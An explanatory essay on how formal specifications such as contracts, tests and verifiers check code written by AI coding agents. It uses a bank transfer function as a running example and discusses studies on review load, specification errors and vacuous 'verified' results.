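# Formal specifications for checking code written by AI agents, and what they leave out

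## What a formal specification is, and why AI-written code needs one

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a language exact enough for a machine to check the program against it. Most software has none, mainly because of cost. Its requirements are in tickets, emails and the memory of whoever asked for it, and programmers check the code by reading it and running it on examples. Researchers have known for decades how to prove programs correct, but *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) observes that review and testing remained the cheaper way to get assurance for code that ships. That approach depended on people being able to read what other people wrote. AI systems now write a large and growing share of new code, and human reviewers have not kept up.

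### A transfer between two accounts

Suppose a bank asks for a function, `transfer(a, b, n)`, that moves an amount n from account a to account b. The bank wants eight things of it:

1. The balances change by exactly n: a loses n and b gains n.
2. No account ends up overdrawn.
3. A retried request does not move the money twice.
4. Every accepted transfer eventually settles.
5. The response reveals nothing about the other customer's balance.
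6. 99% of requests get an answer within 200 milliseconds.
7. Customers understand the confirmation screen.
8. The bank holds suspicious transfers for review.

Retries matter because networks fail. A customer's phone sends the request, loses the connection before the answer arrives, and sends the request again.

It is easy to leave something out of such a list. In *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, Marron (2026) specifies a similar function, a payment call that an AI agent might make on a customer's behalf. The simplest version gives only the input types (an amount in dollars and two accounts), so it allows a negative or absurdly large amount. Marron adds a condition that the amount is positive and within the customer's limit, then a list of the resources the call may touch, then a rule that a payment above the limit needs an earlier approval for the same payee and amount. Marron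 acknowledges in a footnote that the finished specification still allows double payment, the problem that the bank's requirement 3 roughly covers.

Three terms cover most of what people write in specifications of this sort. A precondition is what must hold before a piece of code runs, and the caller is responsible for it. Here the bank might require that n is positive and that a and b are different accounts. A postcondition is what the code guarantees when it finishes, given its precondition. Write bal(x) for the balance of account x before the call and bal′(x) for the balance after it, and requirement 1 becomes

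bal′(a) = bal(a) − n and bal′(b) = bal(b) + n.

An invariant is a condition that holds at every point, or at every step of a loop or system. Requirement 2 is naturally written as the invariant bal(x) ≥ 0 for every account x.

Even this short specification involves decisions that are easy to miss in the English. Accounts a and b must differ because, if they were the same, one balance would have to both fall and rise by n, which is impossible for a positive n. If account a holds less than n, requirements 1 and 2 conflict. The bank can make sufficient funds a precondition, so the caller must check for them, or it can have the function refuse the request and leave every balance unchanged. Either is reasonable, but an agent given only the English has to pick one and may not mention that it did.

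### Verification, validation and the tools

Verification checks that the code meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification and the product are what people wanted. Machines can do much of the verification. Validation depends on people because, as *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out, only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

Lahiri gives the example of a user asking for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical AI-written program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number. Some users would have wanted 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed entirely. If the specification encodes the wrong reading, the program passes verification but still isn't what the user wanted. Similarly, if the bank's specification omitted retries, a function that pays twice on a retry would pass.

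Specifications range from a few tests to a complete logical description, and the tools that check them differ mainly in how many runs of the program they cover. A test runner executes the code on chosen inputs and compares each result with the expected one. A program verifier, such as Dafny or Verus, translates the code and specification into logical formulas. An automatic solver, usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, then tries to prove that no permitted input can lead to a broken postcondition. With a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI system writes the proof and a small trusted program checks every step. A model checker explores the reachable states of a model of the system, such as all the ways two simultaneous transfers can interleave, to see whether a property can fail. In the classic process that *Specula* (2026) describes, human experts write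 the specification for the model checker. A runtime monitor checks the program while it is in use and reports or blocks any execution that breaks a stated condition.

In the strict sense, formal verification means mathematically proving a formal property against a formal model of a program and the environment in which it runs, as *Neuro-Formal Verification* defines it. Passing many tests does not provide such a proof, although each test is still a small specification that a machine can check.

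### How a coding agent works, and why review falls behind

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code with little human help. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A coding agent consists of a large language model and a program that gives the model tools. As Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, the model can read files, edit them and run arbitrary commands, and the output of each tool is added to the text from which the model works out its next step.

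Given the bank's request, an agent would typically look through the existing code for similar functions, write `transfer`, write and run tests for it, fix whatever fails, and open a pull request, which is a proposed change that joins the shared code once someone merges it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes much the same sequence. The agent bases the tests on its own reading of the request, so if it has misread the request, the wrong code is likely to pass them.

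Companies that build AI systems use them to write much of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The share is much lower elsewhere. A study in *Science*, cited by Fortune (2026), put it at about 29% of Python functions by US developers on GitHub, the largest host of shared code. But GitHub's total volume is also growing, from roughly one billion commits (recorded changes) in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026,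 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The effect on review is clearest in a study of one firm. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers until April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company was unusually keen to adopt AI and set no limit on tool budgets, so other firms have probably not moved as far.

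Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the exact numbers call for some caution. Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, and they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

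It is less clear whether each AI-written change is also harder to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging.

### How bad is the code?

The evidence on defects in AI-written code is mixed. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis, which scans code without executing it, before and after each of 302,600 AI-authored commits in 6,299 repositories. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, and 22.7% of the issues remained in the latest version of the code. But 89.3% of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without making it wrong.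 *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found 30.3% more static-analysis warnings and 41.6% more complexity in open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Both increases lasted, but development sped up significantly only in the first two months.

Security looks worse, at least under some conditions. Sun and colleagues took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a known memory-safety flaw had once occurred, blanked out the code, and asked agents to fill it in. They varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the relevant safety check. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of 2026, produced a version that withstood the known attack 91% of the time with safe code nearby and 42% of the time with unsafe code nearby. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five models. In a second setting, where agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones,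 flawed neighbours lowered security by only 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours, so the effect seems to depend heavily on how much the task relies on existing code. `transfer` would rely on it a good deal. If the bank's older payment functions skip the overdraft check, the new one may well skip it too.

By contrast, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by humans and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. Their data end in November 2025 and cover only Python. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. Revert rates also did not rise at the firm that He and colleagues studied. But a fault has to be noticed before anyone reverts it, and fewer people are looking.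 He and colleagues warn that such measures miss defects and incidents. I read these results as evidence against the idea that agents are simply sloppier than people, but not as proof that their code is fine.

The case for specifications holds even if an agent's changes are as reliable as a human's. Three times as many changes contain about three times as many defects, and reviewers read a smaller share of the changes carefully.

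### Why not let agents do the reviewing?

One response to the queue is to stop having people review most changes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that having agents write code and humans review it is a dead end. It argues instead that an independent agent should do the reviewing, and that people should step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said that their organisations already rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote.

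This does catch bugs. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and estimated that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but leaves two thirds undetected. Sun and colleagues found that agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review their own vulnerable code. The harder problem is that a reviewer, human or AI, needs to know what the code should do. With only the bank's one-line request, a reviewer has to guess how to resolve the same ambiguities as the agent that wrote the function, and may well guess the same way. A specification gives the reviewer something fixed to check against. It is also usually much shorter than the code, so a person who cannot read ten thousand lines of code may still be able to read a one-page specification of what the code must do.

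Writing the proofs used to be the obstacle because few people could do it. *Neuro-Formal Verification* notes that the AI agents that created the demand for verification have turned out to be unexpectedly good at writing code and proofs in languages built for it. Investors are funding work in this area. Axiom Math, a startup with about 20 employees that began with mathematical proofs and is moving into code, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it*. Metz, writing for The New York Times that autumn, links the newer ventures to the fear that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, but adds that someone must first specify how the application should behave. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) likewise argues that as agents get better at code and proofs, the bottleneck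 shifts to turning an informal wish into the right formal specification.

Some of what people want from code may be impossible to specify formally. The Indian Express quotes the computer scientist Bogdan Vasilescu as saying, "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct." So anyone who has to accept or reject an agent's code needs to know what formal specifications establish about that code, and what is left out if nobody writes any other kind. Some of the gaps come from the tools. A bank can state in logic that a response reveals nothing about another customer's balance, but no single run of the program can show whether that is true. Other gaps are more fundamental, because nobody knows how to write a requirement like "customers understand the confirmation screen" as a formula.

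## Writing the specification

Much of the work of writing a specification is finding the decisions that a request leaves open. Take the request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Let s be the list that goes in, r the list that comes out, and count(x, s) the number of times that x occurs in s. In logic, the two readings of the request are:

- keep one copy: x is in r exactly when count(x, s) ≥ 1
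- remove repeated numbers: x is in r exactly when count(x, s) = 1

They differ by one symbol. They give the same result on a list without repeats, so a test on 1, 2, 3 cannot distinguish them.

Neither formula is complete. Lahiri writes the second reading as two Python assertions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. For the input 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, these correctly accept 1, 3, 4. They also accept 4, 3, 1, 1, because they restrict neither the order of the result nor how often a number may appear in it. Most users would also want the result to contain no repeats and to keep the input's order. Under the first reading, even the order is ambiguous, because keeping the first copy of 2 gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and keeping the last gives 1, 3, 2, 4.

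### A contract for `transfer`

The bank's function needs the same treatment. A precondition and a postcondition together make up a contract. With bal and bal′ again standing for balances before and after the call, a first contract for `transfer(a, b, n)` has this precondition:

- a ≠ b
- 0 ≤ n ≤ bal(a)

and this postcondition:

- bal′(a) = bal(a) − n
- bal′(b) = bal(b) + n
- bal′(c) = bal(c) for every account c other than a and b

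The lower bound on n prevents theft. Without it, a call to `transfer(a, b, −50)` would take 50 from b and give it to a, and all three equations would still hold. Zero is allowed because moving nothing does no harm. A bank that wants to refuse empty transfers can write `0 < n` instead.

The last line is easy to forget because other customers don't appear in the request and a human programmer would take it for granted. Without it, a function that moves n correctly and also empties account c meets the contract. A more plausible example is an agent writing a function that charges a fee or a rounding correction to a third account.

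The line also matters to code that calls `transfer`. A program verifier normally checks a caller using the contract of the function it calls, not the function's body. Suppose a payroll program pays from a to b and then from c to d. Before the second payment, the verifier has to prove that c still holds enough money, which it can do only if the contract for `transfer` guarantees that the first payment did not change c's balance. Such a clause is called a frame condition. This one covers only balances, so the function could still delete a log or send an email. A fuller frame condition would list everything that the function may change.

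Under the contract, the total money in the bank stays the same, since b gains what a loses and no other balance changes. If no account was overdrawn before the call, none is overdrawn after it. The new balance of a is bal(a) − n, which is at least zero because n ≤ bal(a), and no other balance falls. So the contract covers the bank's first two requirements.

It covers the second only if callers cooperate, though, because n ≤ bal(a) is a precondition. If a caller asks to move 200 from an account that holds 100, the contract guarantees nothing, and a function that overdraws the account still meets it. That is a reasonable division of labour inside a verified program, where the verifier proves at every call that the precondition holds. It works badly when the call comes from a phone app that nobody has verified. Even an app that checks the balance first may be too late, because another transfer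 can empty the account in between. For callers like these, the bank can drop the precondition and use a longer postcondition:

- if a ≠ b and 0 ≤ n ≤ bal(a), the function reports success and the three equations hold
- otherwise, the function reports a refusal and every balance stays the same

Now the function has to prevent the overdraft. This difference matters when an agent writes the contract, because the easiest way to get a proof to pass is often to add a precondition, which removes inputs the code would otherwise have to handle. A reviewer can read the preconditions as a list of what callers must guarantee, and check that they do.

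The bank's third requirement, that a retry must not move the money twice, cannot be expressed in this contract, because the function receives the same inputs for a retry as for a genuine second request for the same amount. `transfer` needs another input that identifies the request, and the system needs a record of the identifiers it has already handled. The contract can then require that a repeated identifier changes no balance. In this case, writing the specification shows that the function's interface is wrong before anyone has written the function.

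### Four forms of specification

Lahiri distinguishes four forms of specification, from single examples to whole languages. For `transfer` they compare roughly as follows.

| Form | For `transfer` | What a pass guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests | Start with 100 and 20, move 30, expect 70 and 50 | Correct results on the inputs tried | Someone must work out the right answers |
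| Runtime contracts | Assertions that compare balances before and after each call | No violation of the assertions on the calls made so far | Slower code, and errors surface only when they happen |
| Logical contracts | The contract above, written for Dafny or Verus | Correct results for every permitted input | A proof, and people who can read the notation |
| Domain-specific languages | A description from which a tool generates the code | Generated code that matches the description | Someone must first build the language and its code generator |

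The clause about other accounts shows how much the form matters. A test can check it only for the few accounts it sets up. A runtime contract would have to compare every balance in the bank before and after each call, which is far too slow with millions of accounts. Programmers would probably check only the total or leave the clause out. In a logical contract, the clause takes one line and adds no running time, because the verifier checks it beforehand.

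Tests and runtime contracts have the advantage of working in any mainstream programming language. Lahiri also stresses that the forms complement each other. For example, a few tests can show that a draft postcondition is wrong before anyone tries to use it in a proof.

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on the same range, adds types to the list. A refinement type attaches a condition to an ordinary type, such as an integer that must be greater than zero, and the compiler rejects code that could break the condition. A type for amounts that excluded negative numbers would prevent the theft described above in every function that used it. But the essay argues that a full specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. That seems right for whole applications, but much less so for `transfer`, where the contract takes five lines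 and the code has to handle a database, simultaneous requests and failures.

### When the specification generates the code

Network parsers are the best-developed case of the fourth form. A parser reads an incoming message and identifies its parts, and attackers often send it malformed messages. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the code that reads TCP headers in the Linux kernel. It had been in the kernel for nearly 20 years when developers patched it in 2019 to stop it from reading outside its memory.

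3D is a small language for describing message formats. A programmer lists the fields of a message and the conditions on each, for instance that a one-byte field must be 0, 1 or 2. A tool called EverParse turns the description into a C parser, with a proof that the parser is memory-safe and accepts exactly the messages that fit the description. But getting the descriptions right is slow. Engineers at Microsoft took 18 months to produce about 5,000 lines of 3D for networking software, including part of Windows 11.

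3DGen uses AI agents to write the description. The 2024 version used GPT-4 in three roles: one agent read the RFC (the public document that defines an internet standard), one wrote 3D, and one ran the tools and passed on the results. Once a draft compiled, a test generator translated it into formulas and used an automatic solver to find messages the draft would accept and others it would reject. Wireshark, a widely used network analyser, then checked the same messages. If its results differed from the draft's, the agents revised the draft, up to 15 times per attempt.

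The agents had five attempts at each of 20 formats, and for 9 formats they produced at least one description that agreed with Wireshark. The researchers traced the other 11 failures to disagreements between Wireshark and the RFC, usually because Wireshark accepts messages that the RFC rules out. Two researchers corrected Wireshark's verdicts by hand, and all 20 formats then had a passing description. I would put more weight on the 9 than on the 20, because the corrections involved judgement. For example, the RFC for RTP, a format for audio and video, states that it defines version 2 but doesn't explicitly require a parser to reject other versions. The agents' descriptions required version 2, and the researchers changed the verdicts to match.

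A description that passed the tests could still be wrong. The agents produced several passing descriptions for 8 formats, and for 7 of these, at least two descriptions differed in what they accepted. One description of ARP, which matches network addresses to devices, had an extra field that accepted any data left over at the end of a message. It passed because none of the invalid test messages had leftover data. Fakhoury and colleagues also compared the results with seven descriptions handwritten by experts. Three of the experts' descriptions were wrong, and two of the agents' lacked a condition they needed.

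The main weakness of generating code from a specification is that errors in the specification carry over into the code. EverParse rules out coding errors, but it can't correct a wrong description of the format. If someone describes a two-byte number and forgets to state that network formats put the more significant byte first, EverParse will generate a parser that is proven to match the description but reads the bytes in the wrong order.

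### Who writes it

A person or an agent can write the specification, or they can divide the work. A person at the bank knows what the bank wants but probably doesn't know how to write it in Dafny. An agent can write Dafny quickly, but it has to infer what the bank wants from the request and the existing code.

In September 2025 researchers discussed this kind of work at a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Specification Engineering*, the seminar's report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, records that the participants could not agree on what a specification is. Some meant a description of expected behaviour, and others thought that nearly any software artefact could count, including the code. They agreed more on the role of AI. One working group warned of bias when the same model writes both the code and the specification. A misreading then ends up in both, as happens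 when an agent writes its own tests. The group thought language models were useful for proposing and explaining specifications, but that people were still needed to understand and validate the specifications and choose between alternatives.

At the seminar, Castillo-Effen, an engineer at Lockheed, reported preliminary results from a comparison of people and AI agents given the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed specifications, but they fixed details too early, let one error lead to others, and drifted in their use of terms. He called the results "specifictions". Another group thought non-experts should not model a field with an AI system's help, because they cannot judge what it produces. On that view, the bank needs someone who knows banking to check the contract, and it matters less whether that person is trained in logic.

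How the agent writes the formulas also affects whether that person can check them. According to Chechik and colleagues, Maoz and Shevrin tested 59 logical formulas on 181 people and found that removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped comprehension most. "n ≤ bal(a)" is easier to check than the equivalent "it is not the case that n > bal(a)".

TiCoder, introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), asks the user about examples instead of formulas. A language model writes several versions of a function and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every version. It then shows the user the test that divides the versions most evenly and asks whether the function should pass it. The score for a test is the size of the smaller group (those that pass or those that fail) divided by the size of the larger. Suppose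 the model has written six functions for removing duplicates, three that keep one copy of a repeated number and three that remove every copy. A test in which 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4 splits them three to three and scores 1, so either answer eliminates half of them. A test on a list without repeats puts all six in the same group and scores 0. TiCoder keeps the tests that the user approves as a small specification.

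Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied whether judging proposed tests helps people evaluate AI-written code. Fifteen participants each did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had five candidate functions written by GPT-3.5, four of them with bugs. When participants simply saw all five, they reached the right verdict 40% of the time. When they first judged two proposed tests as right or wrong, they reached it significantly more often, 84% of the time, and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they reached it 64% of the time, which did not differ significantly from 40%.

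Lahiri describes the 15 as professional developers, but nine of them came from academia. The researchers had also chosen tests that would catch one or two of the bad candidates, so some of the benefit came from that choice. One task involved a function that finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Every participant who was shown the list 1, 2, 4, 6 and the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. With TiCoder, a wrong answer like that eliminates every correct version of the function.

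This experiment is old by the standards of 2026 and used very small functions, whereas coding agents now write whole features. Lahiri notes that generating many versions to compare takes a lot of computation as the code grows. But its way of choosing questions still makes sense. An agent unsure about `transfer` would do better to ask the bank what should happen when the account holds 100 and the customer sends 200 than to ask it to approve a page of Dafny.

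### How well agents write specifications now

The most direct evidence comes from *Verus-SpecGym*, which tested six models in spring 2026 on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. For each problem, the agent received the English statement and had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, which checks Rust programs. It could run Verus and revise its work, using up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

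Grading the specifications was the hard part. The researchers extended a Verus feature that turns a specification into an ordinary program, so that they could run each specification on concrete cases. This avoided the expense of having an expert write a reference specification for each problem. A specification had to accept every valid input and correct output, and reject every invalid input and wrong output. Many cases came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's solutions, which makes them much tougher than typical tests.

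| Model | Problems with a specification that passed every case |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% |

The last three models are open, and many of their failures were specifications that did not compile. The other errors fell into three groups. Some specifications left out a fact about the input, such as that a list is sorted, which might make a correct program impossible to prove. Some rejected correct answers. Others accepted wrong ones, which is the most dangerous error because a verifier could then certify a faulty program. For example, a specification for finding the first position of a number in a list might require only that the number be at the reported position, so it would also accept the position of a later occurrence. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted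 everything they should on 76.6% of problems, but they both accepted and rejected everything they should on only 57.8%.

A model that can write the code for a problem may still fail to specify it correctly. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 153 of 187 problems in Python, even though it had written a faulty specification for every one of them. Each problem had a single correct output for every input. The model also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but were wrong.

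These models are no longer the newest, and later ones would probably score higher. But a competition problem defines the permitted inputs and required output far more carefully than a bank's one-line request does, and each solution fits in one file. A specification can also pass a finite set of cases and still be wrong. I expect the chance that an agent correctly specifies a typical piece of company software is lower than 77.8%.

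### Software without a specification to recover

All of this assumes that a right specification exists. Galois, a research company that has long done formal verification for clients, doubts that this is true for most software. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* imagines aliens who will destroy the Earth unless humanity delivers a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. That would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it because they have already verified another compiler. If the aliens wanted a verified web browser instead, the project would fail at the start because nobody can state precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

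On this account, formal verification has succeeded in unusual areas: compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems). Their specifications are mathematically simple, clearly bounded, agreed on and slow to change. Most other systems have too many partial, contradictory descriptions, including slides, manuals, tests and the team's habits. When Galois told clients that their system did not match its documents, they often answered that the difference didn't matter or that the team had changed that part months ago.

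Galois's best evidence is its own work on PDF. The format has a maintained standard and many working programs, and the company spent several years trying to formalise it. PDF readers try to open damaged files, since users blame the reader when a file fails to open, and each reader repairs the damage differently. For most of the files in a large collection, the researchers could not tell whether the file should count as good or bad. Their final specification matched neither what real readers do nor what people think readers should do. An article in Communications of the ACM similarly calls specification the Achilles' heel of formal verification and points out that even basic software building blocks lack agreed specifications.

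The 3DGen results suggest that the two kinds of software are less clearly separated than this. Network formats are among the easy cases, yet Wireshark and the RFCs differed on 11 of the 20. Making proofs easier to produce will not remove such differences. As Galois puts it, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," so someone still has to decide which behaviour is right.

I find the argument convincing against complete specifications of most large systems but much weaker against partial ones, and Galois largely accepts this. It grants that most systems follow some formal specification in their core, and that a test case is a limited specification that developers find useful immediately. Lahiri goes further, replying that a few specifications already act as guardrails when they target the points where a request is most likely to be misread, and that a team can add more where reliability matters.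 Some evidence supports this. On a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight, including some that an established tool had missed.

A partial specification can also apply to many programs or functions. The Rust compiler checks that safe Rust code makes no memory errors, whatever the program is for, and Galois counts this as a formal specification. Similarly, the bank could require every function that moves money between its own accounts to leave the total unchanged, without specifying any of those functions in full. The check would catch a transfer that creates or destroys money, but not one that pays the wrong customer.

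## Checking that the specification says what was meant

If a specification requires only that every transfer leave the bank's total unchanged, a verifier would accept a correct transfer function and also a function that does nothing. The verifier compares the code with the specification, not with the request behind it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used 182 small Dafny examples in which the contract and its English description disagree, and Dafny verifies all of them.

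A machine cannot check on its own whether the contract matches what the bank wants, because only people at the bank know what that is. It can compare the contract with what those people have already settled, such as examples with known answers, and show them any disagreement.

### Measuring a specification with examples

A specification is sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects wrong ones. Lahiri describes a way to measure both with tests, before anyone has written the code. Each test has an input i and a correct output o. S(i, o) means that the specification accepts output o for input i.

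- The specification is sound on the tests if S(i, o) holds for every one of them.
- To measure completeness, someone alters the correct outputs to get wrong outputs o′. The score is the share of pairs (i, o′) for which S(i, o′) fails.

Suppose accounts a, b and c hold 100, 50 and 20. A transfer of 30 from a to b should leave (70, 80, 20). The table shows how three specifications treat five wrong results. The second specification is the contract from the previous section without its line about other accounts.

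| Wrong result | Mistake | Total unchanged | Contract without the line on other accounts | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 50, 20) | Nothing moved | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| (70, 50, 20) | b received nothing | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| (100, 80, 20) | a paid nothing | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| (70, 80, 0) | c lost its money | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| (80, 70, 20) | Only 20 moved | accepts | rejects | rejects |
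| **Completeness** | | **60%** | **80%** | **100%** |

All three accept (70, 80, 20), so they are sound on this test. Both measures are needed, because a specification that rejects everything would score 100% on completeness.

The completeness score depends heavily on the choice of wrong results. If a tool altered one balance at a time, the total would change every time, and the "total unchanged" rule would score 100%. Lahiri therefore wants the alterations to resemble real mistakes made by people and AI systems. The score also depends on the number of tests. If this example were the only test, a specification that required the balances 70, 80 and 20 would score perfectly but be useless for any other transfer.

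Contracts for Dafny or Verus are often hard to run on examples because they cover infinitely many numbers, whereas "every other account keeps its balance" is easy to check with three accounts. VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark of Rust programming problems, includes a check called Post2Exe that handles this much as *Verus-SpecGym* does. Post2Exe translates the postcondition into an ordinary program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs.

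Measuring soundness and completeness on outputs like this does not test the precondition. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple requirement to take an integer x and return any larger integer y. The paper tests several contracts on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with two correct and two wrong outputs for each input. The contract y > x scored perfectly, but so did a contract with the same postcondition and a precondition that no input can satisfy, which guarantees nothing. The paper therefore adds a third measure, the share of required inputs that the precondition admits, which was zero for the second contract.

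The weaker contract y ≥ x accepted half of the wrong outputs, and the stricter contract y = x + 1 rejected half of the correct ones. The stricter contract is less harmful because any program that meets it also meets the requirement, whereas a program that meets y ≥ x may return x itself, which the requirement doesn't allow.

The test software can fail as well. When Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 189 tasks in four ways, 469 of the 756 attempts did not pass the tests. But 357 of those came with explicit errors from the test software, so they are weak evidence about the specifications.

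### How a wrong specification passes

The simplest faulty contract has no postcondition. Dafny would still check that the code terminates and never reads outside an array, but a `transfer` with an empty body would pass. Contracts like this are vacuous because a program can satisfy them without doing the required work.

Other contracts look complete but use an implication where they need an equivalence. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the numbers that two lists s and t have in common. It required the result r to contain no repeats, and it required that

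x is in r ⇒ x is in s and x is in t.

This specification only restricts what may appear in r, so an empty list always satisfies it, yet expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The correct condition replaces the arrow ⇒ with ⇔, so that r must also contain every number the lists share. The automated measures exposed this mistake and several wrong labels elsewhere in the collection.

The bank could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its contract required only that the balances change correctly when `transfer` reports success and stay the same when it reports a refusal. A function that refuses every request would meet this contract, even though both requirements sound right. The version in the previous section avoids this by stating when the function must succeed.

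A misplaced implication can also stop a specification from constraining most inputs. Nair and colleagues found one in the reference answer to a benchmark problem about the area of a triangle. Its author apparently wanted one condition for a base of zero and another for every other base. As written, both conditions apply only when the base is zero, so an area of 999 satisfies the reference for a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3. An AI system that wrote the correct formula would not match the official answer.

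If no input can satisfy a precondition, any claim about all permitted inputs is automatically true and therefore provable. For example, in *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took a correct step from a mathematical solution and made it false by changing a 45 to a 51. The step assumed that 3^x = 5. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, correctly treated x as a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so Lean could prove the false claim.

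In banking software, the cause might be a convention about data. Suppose the bank stores a daily limit of 0 to mean "no limit", and the contract requires 0 < n ≤ limit(a). That precondition excludes every transfer from an account without a limit. Verifying a caller would expose the problem, but the proof would not cover such requests from an unverified phone app.

A condition's name can make the last kind of fault hard to notice. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) describes a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition refers to a condition called `MaxCorrect`, whose definition only requires the result to be non-negative, so the function can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. In the extreme case, the definition is just `true`. Someone who reads the contract but doesn't look up the definition will probably miss the fault.

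### How much a "verified" label covered

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often verified programs had a contract worth proving. They rebuilt a published system in which an AI model writes Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran the system with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each problem in three sets of short programming tasks. They then checked the results at three levels: whether Dafny accepted the program, whether the program had any postcondition, and whether a postcondition named a condition or function from a separate specification.

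| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepted the program (share of all attempts) | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| It had a postcondition (share of accepted programs) | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| The postcondition was tied to a separate specification (share of accepted programs) | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 92.6% of the programs passed the basic tests. The low figures come largely from the design of the system, whose instructions included an example program without a postcondition. The example listed expected results as `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. So "99.1% verified" was accurate, but for about 95% of those programs Dafny had proved only routine properties such as termination, not that the answers were right.

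The 1.9% figure is harder to interpret because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a postcondition can be meaningful without naming anything from a separate specification. If a function should double its input, "the result equals 2x" is all it needs, yet that postcondition would fail their third check. The check would also pass a postcondition that names a condition that is always true. The 5.3% figure is therefore better evidence of how rarely the system proved anything about results, since a program without a postcondition has no contract that could be misjudged.

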